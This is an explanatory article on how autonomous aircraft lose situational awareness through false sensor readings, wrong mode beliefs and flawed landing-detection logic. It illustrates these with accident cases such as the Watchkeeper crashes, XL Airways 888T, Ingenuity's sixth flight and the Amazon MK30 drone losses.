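# Situational awareness failures in autonomous aircraft

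## What an autonomous aircraft knows and how it can be wrong

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones flying without pilots over a test range in Oregon cut power to their propellers in mid-air, one at 217 feet and the other at 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The software on each drone had wrongly registered a landing.

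An autonomous aircraft flies using an internal model, a set of numbers and labels in memory that represent its own condition and its surroundings. The software builds this model from sensor readings, stored data such as maps, and assumptions that engineers programmed before take-off. In aviation, *situational awareness* means knowing the relevant facts about oneself and one's surroundings, what they mean and what will happen next. Engineers now apply this pilots' term to machines too. Saying that a machine "knows" something means only that the values in its memory match the world closely enough to act on. Situational awareness fails when there is a *divergence*, a difference between the model and reality large enough to change what the aircraft should do.

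### The loop from sensing to action

Autonomous aircraft repeatedly sense, estimate, decide and act. This loop is easiest to see in a slow task such as taxiing. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) models an aircraft that must drive itself from its parking position to the start of a runway, following painted centre lines and stopping where signs require it to wait.

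Sensing produces raw readings, such as satellite position fixes, accelerations and turn rates from an inertial unit, and camera images. Estimating combines these into a *state estimate*, the computed best guess of the aircraft's *state*. The state is the set of quantities that describe the aircraft at a given moment, such as its position, speed, attitude and whether it is on the ground. In the taxi system, the state estimate is part of a wider world model that also includes the airport map and the health of the aircraft's subsystems. Deciding uses the world model to produce a route, then a trajectory along the route, then corrections that keep the aircraft on the trajectory. Acting turns those corrections into throttle, steering and brake commands. The aircraft moves, the sensors take new readings, and the loop repeats.

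Each step passes on far less information than it receives. The estimator may reduce a camera image to a single distance from the centre line. The steering function receives only that distance, so it cannot detect when the distance is wrong. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the aircraft makes decisions using only its internal model, while safety requirements concern the external world. They treat the gap between model and world as a measure of what the aircraft does not know, and designers can guarantee safety only if they keep that gap within a known limit.

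In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) also separate the question of whether the model is accurate from whether the actions are safe given the model. They argue that conventional software can usually check the actions, so most of the difficulty lies in making the model accurate enough. Their standard is that any action that is safe in the model must also be safe in the world, but the model may rule out actions that would have been safe. For example, a drone whose model places a tree five metres too close makes a needless detour, which is acceptable.

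Aircraft do not always have a safe side to err on. An altitude estimate that is too low helps keep a cruising drone clear of hills, but it can make a landing drone stop its motors while it is still in the air.

### Endsley's three levels, for a human and for a machine

The standard account of situational awareness comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divided it into perception of the elements in the environment, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their status into the near future. A delivery drone descending into a garden perceives laser returns and image patches at certain coordinates. It comprehends them by classifying the returns as a washing line and recognizing that the line crosses its descent path. It projects by computing the time until it reaches the line. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), which applies these levels to self-driving cars,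 places situational awareness between perception and planning, and notes that projection overlaps considerably with planning.

The levels of situational awareness can fail separately. Jha and colleagues describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so perception in the narrow sense worked. But the software then kept changing the pedestrian's label between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown". With each change, it stopped using the earlier track to predict the pedestrian's path, so the car never established a trajectory.

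*Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) reports that 88% of major airline accidents associated with pilot error involved a problem with situational awareness. Of those, 72% involved perception, 22% comprehension and 6% projection. These proportions are likely to differ for machines. In a set of incidents involving air traffic controllers, about half of the perception errors were failures to monitor or observe data, most often because a task had distracted the controller. A processor that polls its altimeter at a fixed rate does not get distracted, so its perception failures are more likely to come from bad or missing data.

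Other human errors on Endsley's list apply to drones almost unchanged. One is over-reliance on default values, such as a standard payload weight that nobody updated. Another is over-projection of current trends, as when a drone's software predicts that a turning aircraft will fly straight on.

The comparison fails more seriously at comprehension. Many machines classify camera images with neural networks trained on labelled examples. Jha and colleagues argue that such a network does not interpret the world "in any meaningful sense". It applies statistical correlations to patterns of pixels, and changing a few pixels can change the label. A person who understands what a washing line is will rarely fail to recognise it because the light has changed.

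Pilots also differ from autonomous aircraft in their ability to doubt what they perceive. Costello and Xu, in *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, point out that flight schools teach pilots when to question their own perception, and that a pilot who suspects a problem will use other inputs to diagnose it. A machine cross-checks its inputs only where someone has programmed it to. The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) similarly rates autonomous vehicles high on situational awareness but "no" on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. That rating is too sweeping for aircraft, since many carry automatic monitors, but those monitors cover only the faults their designers foresaw.

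### Four kinds of error

Some notation helps to say where a model has gone wrong. Let x be the true state of the aircraft and x̂ ("x-hat") the estimate. Let u be the commands and e the surroundings, meaning wind, terrain, obstacles and other aircraft. The aircraft really moves according to its dynamics f:

x(next) = f(x, u, e)

The software predicts the movement with modelled dynamics f̂ and its own picture of the surroundings, ê:

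x̂(next) = f̂(x̂, u, ê)

It then adjusts the prediction towards the latest sensor readings. A divergence can come from the readings, from a yes-or-no entry in x̂, from f̂ or from ê.

**False measurements** occur when a sensor reports something that does not match x. The adjustment then pulls x̂ away from the truth, even if f̂ is perfect. Costello and Xu measured this effect in a simulation of an uncrewed surveillance aircraft that used a radar and an infrared tracker to follow hostile aircraft. It had to withdraw when one came within 20 nautical miles and flee at 10. They ran 729 combinations of sensor error and recorded the distance between the combined track and the intruder's true position. At 20 nautical miles, each extra degree of angular error in either sensor added roughly 54 to 61 metres to that distance.

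Four senior naval officers advised on the limits of adequate awareness, which were set at 800 metres of error for the first decision and 400 metres for the second. These limits rest on expert opinion and apply only to that task; an 800-metre error would be far too large for a landing. The fitted formula also holds only near the error sizes tested, since it gives a distance of minus 528 metres for perfect sensors. Still, this approach defines poor situational awareness as a gap between truth and estimate that can be measured in metres.

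**A wrong discrete belief.** Some entries in the state take only a few values, such as landed or flying, hovering or cruising. An altitude error of one metre usually makes a command slightly wrong, but a wrong discrete value makes the software follow rules written for a different situation. If the state is wrongly set to landed, for example, the software may stop the motors in flight, which would be correct on the ground. A false measurement often causes the wrong value, as it did for the MK30. In its finding of probable cause for one of the two crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the US National Transportation Safety Board named an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

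**A wrong model of the aircraft itself.** Even if x̂ is exact at the start, f̂ may be wrong. Suppose the software of a hovering drone stores a mass 10% below the true one. Thrust computed to balance the stored weight will be 10% too low. Without correction, the drone accelerates downwards at about one metre per second squared and drops two metres in two seconds, while f̂ predicts no movement. In gentle flight, a controller that compares actual height with target height will add thrust and hide the error.

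The real dynamics can also change in the air. *Models, Perception, Validation* (Rushby, 2022) cites the fatal crash of an X-15, a crewed rocket plane whose control system adapted itself in flight. In Rushby's account, adaptive control became a problem only in combination with other failures, including an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. Software that updates f̂ in flight raises the question of who validates the new version. Rushby notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration favours switching between several models that engineers have validated beforehand.

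**A wrong model of the surroundings.** Here ê differs from e because a tree, wire or vehicle is missing, misplaced or mislabelled. Costello and Xu describe tests of a UH-1 helicopter that could fly resupply missions by itself, using satellite positioning, lidar (laser ranging) and cameras. At least twice, the *safety pilot*, a human aboard who could override the experimental software, had to take control because the helicopter was heading for trees or passing dangerously close to them. The team then made the helicopter wait before moving off, to give its processors more time to model the surroundings, and saw no further path-planning problems. Costello and Xu take this as a hint that awareness depends on sensor quality, but the sensors were the same before and after, so the episode is better evidence about processing time.

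Learned perception can also produce a false ê, because the scene in front of the aircraft may differ from the data the network was trained on, a problem known as *distribution shift*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that such errors inevitably carry through into any symbolic description a system builds on top of its perception, and that engineers should not treat that description as ground truth.

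### Why a divergence can stay hidden

In all four cases the software may be doing exactly what its specification requires. Engineers often write a component's specification as a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about what the component will do. For example, a landing function's contract might be "provided that the ground sensor is correct, stop the motors on touchdown". If the sensor is wrong, the guarantee does not apply, so a function that stops the motors at 200 feet has not violated the contract. Tests that give the function only correct sensor data will always pass.

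Formal proof does not remove the difficulty. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) notes that a guarantee about what an autonomous system will achieve depends on preconditions about how the real world will behave, and that these "may be hard to extract". An engineer can therefore have a valid proof without knowing all the assumptions it depends on.

The software also cannot check its estimate x̂ against the true state x in flight. It can only compare readings, predictions and estimates with one another, and if they all come from the same bad source, they will agree. *Run-time assurance*, in which a trusted monitor limits or replaces the commands of a less trusted controller, protects against dangerous commands, but a monitor that uses the same x̂ will approve a command that is safe in the model but not in reality.

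A situational awareness failure differs from two other ways to lose an aircraft. One is mechanical failure. If a motor seizes and the software correctly registers the loss of thrust, the aircraft may still crash, but its model of the situation was right. The other is a bad decision based on a correct model. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that human operators can decide badly even when their situational awareness is excellent. A planner can do the same if its designers let it pass a mast with too little clearance for gusts it has measured correctly.

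Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the software would still have issued the fatal command if it had the true x, f and e. If so, the fault lies in the decision rules. The X-15 shows why some cases fit more than one category. A damaged control surface is a mechanical failure, but it also becomes a divergence when the controller keeps using the dynamics of an undamaged aircraft.

### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

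The model can be split across separate pieces of software. Many designs have *flight autonomy*, which keeps the aircraft flying and includes the autopilot, and *mission autonomy*, which chooses manoeuvres and tasks and passes them to the flight autonomy. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, different companies work on the two parts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing the mission autonomy, the "AI pilot" that carries out manoeuvres on basic directions from a human operator. The autopilot on General Atomics' YFQ-42A is separate software, and a safety review traced the aircraft's crash in April 2026 to an autopilot miscalculation of weight and centre of gravity.

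A better AI pilot would not have corrected that mistake, because mission autonomy relies on what the flight autonomy reports about the aircraft and on an assumption about which manoeuvres the aircraft can perform. If the flight autonomy's x̂ or f̂ is wrong, mission autonomy will request turns and climbs that don't suit the actual aircraft.

Errors can also pass from mission autonomy to the autopilot. Mission autonomy usually has the more detailed model of the surroundings, including the map, obstacles and other aircraft. If a tree is missing from that model, mission autonomy can send a well-formed command that leads into the tree, and a good autopilot will follow it accurately. Dividing the software lets each team test its own part against its own assumptions, but someone still has to check that the two sets of assumptions agree about the aircraft and where it is.

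The human operator has another model. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, lists divergence between the automation's and the humans' understanding of the aircraft's state as a vulnerability in itself. When the operator is on the ground, agreement between the two is weak evidence that they are right, because the position and altitude on the operator's screen often come from the aircraft's own estimate, x̂.

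## False measurements: blocked probes, outvoted sensors and spoofed satellite signals

The software combines its prediction with the sensor readings to produce the estimate x̂, which goes to both the autopilot and the operator's screen. The more weight the software gives the readings, the more harm a false one can do.

### How software combines a prediction with a measurement

Most navigation software uses some version of the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. For a single quantity, such as height, the update is:

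x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − x̂⁻), where K = P/(P + R)

Here x̂⁻ is the prediction, z is the measurement, and the difference between them, z − x̂⁻, is the *residual*. P and R are the variances of the prediction's error and the sensor's error, where a variance is roughly the square of a typical error. The gain K, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the residual that the software adds to the prediction. A precise sensor has a small R, which brings K close to 1, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading.

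In a simple filter, engineers choose R before the flight, from a data sheet or bench tests. It describes the sensor when it works. Suppose a drone is hovering at exactly 100 metres and the software correctly predicts 100. The prediction's typical error is 2 metres (P = 4) and the altimeter's is supposedly 1 metre (R = 1), so K = 4/5 = 0.8. Now the altimeter develops a fault and reads 120 metres:

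x̂ = 100 + 0.8 × (120 − 100) = 116 metres

The false reading has moved a correct estimate 16 metres too high. It has also made the filter more confident, because the update reduces the variance to (1 − K)P = 0.8 and the calculated typical error from 2 metres to about 0.9.

If P grows back to 4 before the next reading and the altimeter still gives 120, the estimate moves to 119.2 metres. The residuals over three readings are 20, 4 and 0.8 metres, so the disagreement that might have exposed the fault has almost disappeared by the third.

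If the engineers had set R at 400, for a typical error of 20 metres, K would have been about 0.01 and the false reading would have moved the estimate by only 20 centimetres. But that filter would respond very slowly to a working altimeter after a real change in height. Many designs keep a small R and discard any reading whose residual is implausibly large, which catches sudden jumps better than slow drifts.

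The formula assumes that sensor errors are random, centred on zero and independent from one reading to the next. If they are, taking more readings brings the estimate closer to the truth. A blocked tube or a frozen vane repeats the same kind of error, so more readings only lower the filter's calculated uncertainty without correcting the estimate.

### Watchkeeper WK042: a blocked airspeed probe

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone with a wingspan of 11 metres. Its crew sends commands from a ground station, and only the flight computer can move the controls. On 3 February 2017 the contractor Thales was flying one, WK042, through cloud over Cardigan Bay in Wales to test its de-icing system. It crashed into the sea 69 minutes after take-off. The Defence Safety Authority's service inquiry, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018), concluded that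 the most likely cause was a stall brought on by false airspeed readings.

Aircraft usually measure airspeed with a pitot probe, a tube that faces forwards. Air pressing into the tube gives the total pressure, and the still air around the aircraft gives the static pressure. At low speeds the difference between them gives the airspeed v:

p(total) − p(static) = ½ρ₀v²

where ρ₀ is the density of air at sea level. If water blocks the tube, it traps the total pressure at its old value. Static pressure still falls as the aircraft climbs, so the difference grows and the indicated speed rises. In a descent it falls.

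This affects slow aircraft most. At 60 knots and about 3,300 feet, the pressure difference is only 584 pascals, and a climb of 200 feet lowers the static pressure by about 660 pascals. If the blockage holds, the indicated speed rises to 88 knots while the true speed stays at 60. The same blockage and climb would raise a 200-knot aircraft's reading only to about 210. WK042 had a maximum speed of 85 knots and stalled at 43, so an error of 28 knots covered most of its usable speed range.

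WK042 carried two pitot probes of different makes. Each of its two air data units measured the pressure from both probes, which gave the flight computer four readings. The computer compared these with one another and with a reference value it calculated from pitch, throttle, engine speed and air density. It disqualified readings that differed too much and averaged the rest. The computer could use an estimate if every measurement of the angle of the airflow over the wing failed. It had no such fallback for airspeed, and if it disqualified all four pressure readings, it averaged them anyway.

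The first caution appeared at 10:39, indicating that the computer had disqualified at least one pressure reading, and cleared after 14 seconds. The second pilot read out the instruction on the crew's reference card, which was to land as soon as possible, but the commander considered that the caution no longer applied once it had cleared, and he continued the trial. More cautions appeared from 10:56 during the descent. At about 11:05 the aircraft began to pitch up and down, gaining and losing around 200 feet every 27 seconds.

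The inquiry panel described a repeating cycle. When the false airspeed was too high, the computer reduced throttle and raised the nose to slow down. As the aircraft climbed, static pressure fell and the false airspeed rose further. When the blockage cleared briefly or the computer disqualified the reading, the indicated airspeed dropped sharply, so the computer opened the throttle and lowered the nose. Both responses were reasonable given the indicated airspeed. The blockage then formed again, and the cycle restarted.

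An automatic protection was designed to prevent stalls by applying full throttle and levelling the nose when airspeed came within one metre per second of stalling speed. It triggered more than 30 times in the last ten minutes, not always when the aircraft needed it. In the final oscillation, the true airspeed fell below stalling speed while the computer's figure was well above it, so the protection did not trigger. The panel also thought it highly likely that part of the tail had stuck or been damaged by then, and could not rule out that this contributed to the loss of control.

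The false airspeed also corrupted the computer's wind estimate, which was based on the difference between the aircraft's ground speed and airspeed. In 27 seconds, the recorded wind rose from 37 knots to 53 and changed direction by more than 70 degrees. The aircraft's designers at first took this as evidence that a gust had broken the tail. Weather radar and the Met Office's analysis showed no such event, and the panel judged the recorded wind to be an error.

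Most of the wreckage, including the flight computer, was never found. The panel had only the data the aircraft had sent to the ground, at four samples a second, so it could not determine each sensor's readings or exactly when each probe blocked. It identified the airspeed as false because the recorded speed rose while the nose went up and the engine slowed, which is physically impossible. It then calculated the actual airspeed by subtracting wind estimated from weather radar from the aircraft's satellite-derived motion over the ground.

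This makes the missing fallback harder to excuse. Four times in the last few minutes, the computer declared all four pressure readings invalid, so it had detected the fault but had nothing else to steer by. The panel built its own airspeed estimator, using the satellite track and magnetic heading, and showed that it worked on recorded Watchkeeper data.

### What the WK042 inquiry criticised

The designers had known for years that moisture blocked the probes, and had added the second probe, heaters and maintenance procedures to deal with it. They left out the moisture traps common on helicopters because they thought both probes were highly unlikely to block together. But both probes fly through the same cloud, so moisture can block them at the same time, and using a different design for each only partly reduces that risk.

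Earlier flights had shown signs of the problem. On a flight in July 2012, a moving blockage in one probe distorted the average enough to make the aircraft pitch up and down, even though the other probe worked. The designers later changed the rules for rejecting readings. On a flight in January 2016, the new rules removed many bad readings, but the panel found that some stayed in the calculation despite meeting the published criteria for removal. Further investigation found extra conditions in the software that Thales, which was responsible for the safety evidence, had not known about.

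The company's engineers had examined both flights, but according to the Defence Safety Authority they looked for cases where the logic removed bad readings and not for cases where it failed to. The panel called this a source of false confidence. It found no study of how likely a double blockage was, how long one might last or what the aircraft would do. It also criticised the lack of simulator tests that fed the flight software faulty pressure readings, and a trial plan that moved from clear air to searching for icing cloud without short exposures in between.

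The panel acknowledged that some of these criticisms benefit from hindsight. Still, the 2012 flight had already shown a link between the pitching and a blocked probe, even with only one probe blocked.

### Watchkeeper WK043: a standby computer still in ground mode

Seven weeks later, on 24 March 2017, WK043 crashed into the same bay twenty minutes into a training flight. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) describes how the loss began with strange engine readings. Indicated engine speed was normally about 8,000 revolutions per minute, but it swung between zero and more than 12,000 in a fraction of a second, faster than any engine can change speed. The two halves of the flight computer had also recorded different numbers of spikes on the same flight, which pointed to a faulty signal.

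The zero engine speed readings probably came from the software, which had a rule that replaced a reading with zero if it was invalid or changed implausibly within 50 milliseconds. If the software had discarded these readings instead, the rest of the system would have received a gap in the data rather than a false engine speed.

The panel found no evidence that these false readings caused the crash. Watchkeeper's flight computer has two sides, A and B, each able to fly the aircraft. At 10:55 a monitor switched control from side A to side B, most likely because a fuse or capacitor in side A had failed. Side B was running, but it was still in the standby mode used before take-off. Its software treated the aircraft as though it were on the ground, with the throttle expected at idle and the control surfaces at neutral. A stuck-throttle warning appeared because the engine was running at about 6,000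 revolutions per minute. Within about a minute the aircraft was spiralling down.

Side B was in standby because it had missed the command to change mode. That command was sent to each side separately over two radio data links, and neither link had connected to side B. Pre-flight tests had shown this with fault codes 644 and 649. The test operator read the codes out over the radio, and the crew acknowledged them as normal.

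They had reason to think so, because one or both codes had appeared on 45 of 96 flights since January 2015, and in 2014 the manufacturer had advised that either code was acceptable. The advice did not cover both codes appearing together. Side B still had a working link and changed mode as it should when only one code was present, but it stayed in standby for the whole flight when both were. A published maintenance procedure called for replacing parts if the codes persisted, and the panel found no sign that anyone at the airfield followed it.

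The monitor could not detect the problem either, because the regular "stay alive" signal it received from each side carried no information about flight mode. Watchkeeper also had a third layer of protection, a simple controller designed to fly straight and level when both sides fail. The monitor did not switch to it because side B was still sending its signal.

### How far the two causes match

The immediate cause on WK042 was false airspeed data, received by a computer in the right mode, whereas on WK043 a computer in the wrong mode took control. On an earlier WK043 flight, side B recorded the same altitude profile as side A, up to more than 1,000 metres, but its mode stayed at standby throughout, so its altitude data were correct even though its mode was wrong. WK043's crew saw a warning that all four airspeed readings had failed, but only in the final minute, and the Defence Safety Authority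 attributed the warning to the aircraft's attitude as it fell.

Both designs included a backup, but engineers had not made sure that it would work when needed. WK042's second probe could block in the same cloud as the first, and WK043's second computer could pass its health check while unable to fly the aircraft. Crews and engineers had also grown used to the warnings. Both panels recommended better analysis of flight data. The official who commissioned the WK042 inquiry saw a pattern across the Watchkeeper losses that included an incomplete understanding of how the aircraft worked and too little use of simulation.

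### Voting and common-mode failure

WK042's four pressure readings came from only two probes, so one blocked probe could split them two against two. Many aircraft avoid such ties by carrying three sensors. The software takes the middle value and ignores any sensor that stays too far from it. If three sensors read 4, 5 and 17 degrees, the software uses 5 and ignores the sensor reading 17.

Voting among three sensors works when faults are independent. If each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a flight, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × (0.001)², or three in a million. Adding a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an event that disables two together, such as careless washing, makes a double failure more than thirty times as likely. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent sensors or channels wrong together. Adding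 a fourth sensor of the same kind, washed by the same people, might do little to prevent it.

XL Airways Germany flight 888T was lost this way, although it had pilots aboard. The Airbus A320 was on a check flight off Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008, before its return to the airline that owned it. It had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow to measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. A wing stalls when this angle becomes too large, and the A320's computers normally keep pilots from reaching that angle. AIN's *A320 Accident Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft before the flight without properly protecting the sensors, and that water got into two of them.

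The water froze at altitude. According to the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet. The fault was hard to see because their readings were still correct, or nearly so, at that moment. Both vanes had frozen at the angle for cruising flight, so they continued to agree. When the crew slowed the aircraft, the third vane turned to follow the increasing angle and no longer matched the other two. The voting logic kept the two frozen values and rejected the correct one, and the automatic stall protection did not activate.

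This happened at low altitude while the crew was testing that same protection, and all seven people aboard died. *Hands across the sea*, a 2011 paper on the BEA investigation, distinguishes between checking the protection and demonstrating it. In a check, the pilot stops if the protection has not acted by a certain speed, whereas in a demonstration the pilot assumes it will work. The Flight Safety Foundation also lists the crew's lack of training for such flights among the contributing factors, and notes that they did not know ice had blocked the sensors.

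The sensor vote caused the protection to fail, but better piloting could still have saved flight 888T. An autonomous aircraft with the same logic has no pilot to stop the manoeuvre, so it needs a programmed limit that does not depend on the vanes.

Such a limit is possible because other instruments can be used to estimate the angle of attack. With the wings level and no vertical wind, it is roughly the pitch angle minus the angle of the flight path. In those conditions, an aircraft holding its height with its nose 12 degrees up has an angle of attack near 12 degrees, so two vanes that both read 4 degrees are almost certainly wrong. Gyroscopes and accelerometers can supply the comparison, and water from a hose cannot freeze them at the same false reading as the vanes.

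The Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed that relying on one sensor at a time does not solve the problem. On Qantas flight 72, false spikes in the data from a single unit got past software designed to filter them out.

### Ingenuity's sixth flight: good images with the wrong times

An accurate measurement can still mislead if the software attaches the wrong time to it. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had this problem on Mars on 22 May 2021, during its sixth flight. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so the helicopter had to fly itself.

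Ingenuity tracked its motion by reading an inertial unit about 500 times a second. Small errors in those readings accumulate, so a downward-facing camera took 30 images a second to correct them. The software predicted where features on the ground should appear in each image, compared that with where they did appear, and adjusted its estimate of position, speed and attitude. The comparison required the exact time at which the camera took each image.

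About 54 seconds into the flight, one image was lost on its way from the camera. Håvard Grip, NASA's chief pilot for the helicopter, explained that every later image arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The software was therefore comparing each image with its prediction for a different moment.

The size of the error depends on how the aircraft is moving. If the timestamp is wrong by one thirtieth of a second, the interval between two images, a helicopter travelling at 4 metres per second appears about 13 centimetres out of place. If the helicopter is also tilting at 30 degrees per second, the same delay adds a one-degree error in tilt, which shifts the view of the ground by about 17 centimetres from a height of 10 metres. The controller then tilts the helicopter to correct an error that does not exist, which makes the next comparison worse.

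Ingenuity began to swing back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked. It still landed safely, within about five metres of the planned spot. Grip credited the wide stability margin that engineers had built into the controller and an earlier decision to stop using camera images in the last part of the descent. The false corrections ended once the software stopped using the images.

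Voting would not have helped here, since a second camera behind the same faulty timing would have agreed with the first.

### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Satellite navigation lets an aircraft work out its position and the time from radio signals sent by GPS and similar systems. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them.

*Jamming* blocks satellite signals with noise. The receiver loses its position or becomes noticeably less accurate, and the aircraft's software can usually detect this. The Kalman update then has no measurement z, and the uncertainty P grows until another source takes over. *Spoofing* sends false signals that the receiver accepts as real. The receiver then supplies a wrong z, often with the small R of a healthy sensor, and the filter moves the estimate towards it. This generally makes spoofing more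 dangerous, although a drone with no other means of navigation may not survive jamming either.

Several satellite receivers on one aircraft offer little protection against spoofing, because they pick up the same false signals and their readings may agree perfectly. Spoofing is therefore another common-mode failure.

A false position can affect much more than the navigation display. A terrain-warning system that compares position with a stored map may order a climb when no mountain is near, or stay silent when one is. Many aircraft broadcast their position, so the error can also enter nearby aircraft's models of their surroundings. A drone may treat a permitted area as forbidden, or fly in the wrong direction when returning home. Wind calculations also become inaccurate, as they did on WK042, but here the error comes from the ground speed.

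Spoofed satellite signals can also give an aircraft the wrong time. Computers and data links use satellite time to put messages in order, so a large jump in that time can make valid messages look too old to use. Some equipment keeps the wrong date or position after the aircraft leaves the affected area, until someone resets it.

Reports of satellite-navigation interference have risen steeply. The Swedish Transport Agency received 55 in 2023, and 733 in 2025 by 28 August. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported that GPS signal-loss events had increased by 220% worldwide between 2021 and 2024. The Swedish count depends on crews filing reports, which they may do more readily once the problem is well known, and signal loss is a better measure of jamming than of spoofing. Both figures also come mostly from crewed airliners, so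 they don't measure the risk to a drone at 100 metres, where hills and buildings may block a distant transmitter but a small one nearby can be enough to disrupt navigation.

Checking satellite positions against inertial navigation is the most widely available defence against spoofing. If the satellite position jumps by five kilometres while the accelerometers register steady flight, the software can reject the jump. But inertial navigation drifts. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after time t, so with an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A false satellite position that moves away slowly can stay within that growing margin. If the software has been using satellite positions to correct the inertial unit, the false signal may also have corrupted the inertial estimate.

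Signal authentication makes it much harder to pass off invented navigation data as real. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began an operational authentication service in July 2025 that lets suitable receivers check cryptographically that navigation data came from its satellites. The service does not protect against jamming, and it does not fully protect against someone who records genuine signals and retransmits them with a delay.

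Other navigation sources help if they do not share the same weakness. A camera can match the ground to a stored map, though not over open sea or through cloud, and radio beacons on the ground can give distance and direction. The Defence Safety Authority explains that if Watchkeeper lost satellite navigation, it could fall back on calculating its position from the range and direction of its data link, and if that also failed, it could continue by dead reckoning from its last good position. This sequence begins when the satellite position is lost, so to detect spoofing the software would have to compare the data link's position with the satellite position while both still appeared to be working.

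## Mistaking air for ground: how landing detection fails

False readings can also cause errors in an aircraft's *air/ground logic*, the software rules that determine whether it is flying or has landed. Amazon's two MK30s stopped their propellers because their software wrongly determined that they had landed. The same error makes a fixed-wing drone idle its engine and lower its nose, which on a runway would let the front wheel grip and steer.

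### How Watchkeeper registers a landing

Air/ground logic can use several kinds of sensor. A laser or radar altimeter measures the distance to whatever is below, but cloud can reflect a laser beam. A weight-on-wheels switch, also called a squat switch, closes when the ground pushes against the landing gear, but it can jam or snap off. Accelerometers and gyroscopes detect the jolt of touchdown, but a gust can cause a similar jolt.

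Watchkeeper uses both height and motion to detect landing. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains that a prototype also had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear, the same type as on the older Hermes 450 drone. Some of the Hermes switches had failed, and Watchkeeper had to be able to land on rough strips, where a switch was more likely to break, so Thales chose a software algorithm instead. A switch remained on the nose leg, but the landing logic did not use it, and it only stopped the radar and laser payloads from transmitting on the ground.

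The algorithm works in stages:

1. The aircraft reaches the *connect point*, the last waypoint before the final approach, and the flight computer switches on two downward-facing laser altimeters.
2. If the altimeters read less than 1 metre for a tenth of a second, the computer opens a "ground touch window", a short period in which it looks for signs of a touchdown.
3. During the window, the computer calculates a score from the aircraft's motion. If the score stays above 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer registers a ground touch.
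4. The computer then checks for a bounce. If the accelerometers show a load more than about 8% below normal, it registers an "air jump" and waits.
5. When the accelerometers next show an extra load of about 1 metre per second squared, roughly a tenth of gravity, the computer sets the status to "on-ground".

The score in the third stage is:

score = a − q

Here a is the change in vertical acceleration in metres per second squared, positive when the load on the aircraft increases, and q is the pitch rate in degrees per second, negative when the nose is dropping. In a real landing, the main wheels hit the runway and then the nose drops. A jolt of 3 m/s² with the nose dropping at 5 degrees per second gives 3 − (−5) = 8, which counts as a touch.

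But a fast enough nose-down movement can pass the test without a jolt. If an aircraft in flight pitches down at 12 degrees per second, and this reduces the load by 4 metres per second squared, the score is again −4 − (−12) = 8. The inquiry panel noted that a large jolt and a falling nose rarely occur together in normal flight, but the formula does not require both.

The computer allows only one bounce per landing, so the on-ground status then *latches*, or stays set even if the signals that produced it disappear. Aborting the landing resets it. The computer normally aborts automatically if the aircraft has not started rolling freely along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the first low laser readings.

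Latching prevents an aircraft rolling over bumps from switching back and forth between the flying and landed states. But with latching, a disturbance lasting a tenth of a second can also determine what the aircraft does a minute later.

A small error in air/ground logic can destroy the aircraft because a score of 7.1 has the same effect as a score of 70, whereas the harm from an ordinary altitude error is roughly proportional to its size. After the mode changes, the software also stops correcting the aircraft's height, which would normally limit the damage.

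### WK031: turbulence registered as a touchdown

Watchkeeper WK031 crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014, at the end of a training flight with a civilian crew. Forecasters expected thunderstorms, and the runway was wet. According to FlightGlobal, the crew worried that the laser altimeters would perform badly over the wet surface and that the computer would abort the landing if it found a height discrepancy. They selected an override for altimeter differences and then the master override, which disables every automatic abort.

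The master override could also raise the height at which the ground touch window opened from 1 metre to 20. If the override was on and the computer detected a laser altimeter fault or a disagreement late in the approach, the computer rejected both altimeters and used the larger figure, which designers had chosen to allow for errors in satellite height. The Defence Safety Authority confirms that WK031's window opened at 20 metres.

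The aircraft then flew through turbulence while the detection window was open, and its movements satisfied the test for a ground touch while still 10 to 15 feet above the runway. The computer lowered the nose, as it would after a real touchdown, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The landing system indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed. They learned of the crash from a call on the control tower's radio frequency.

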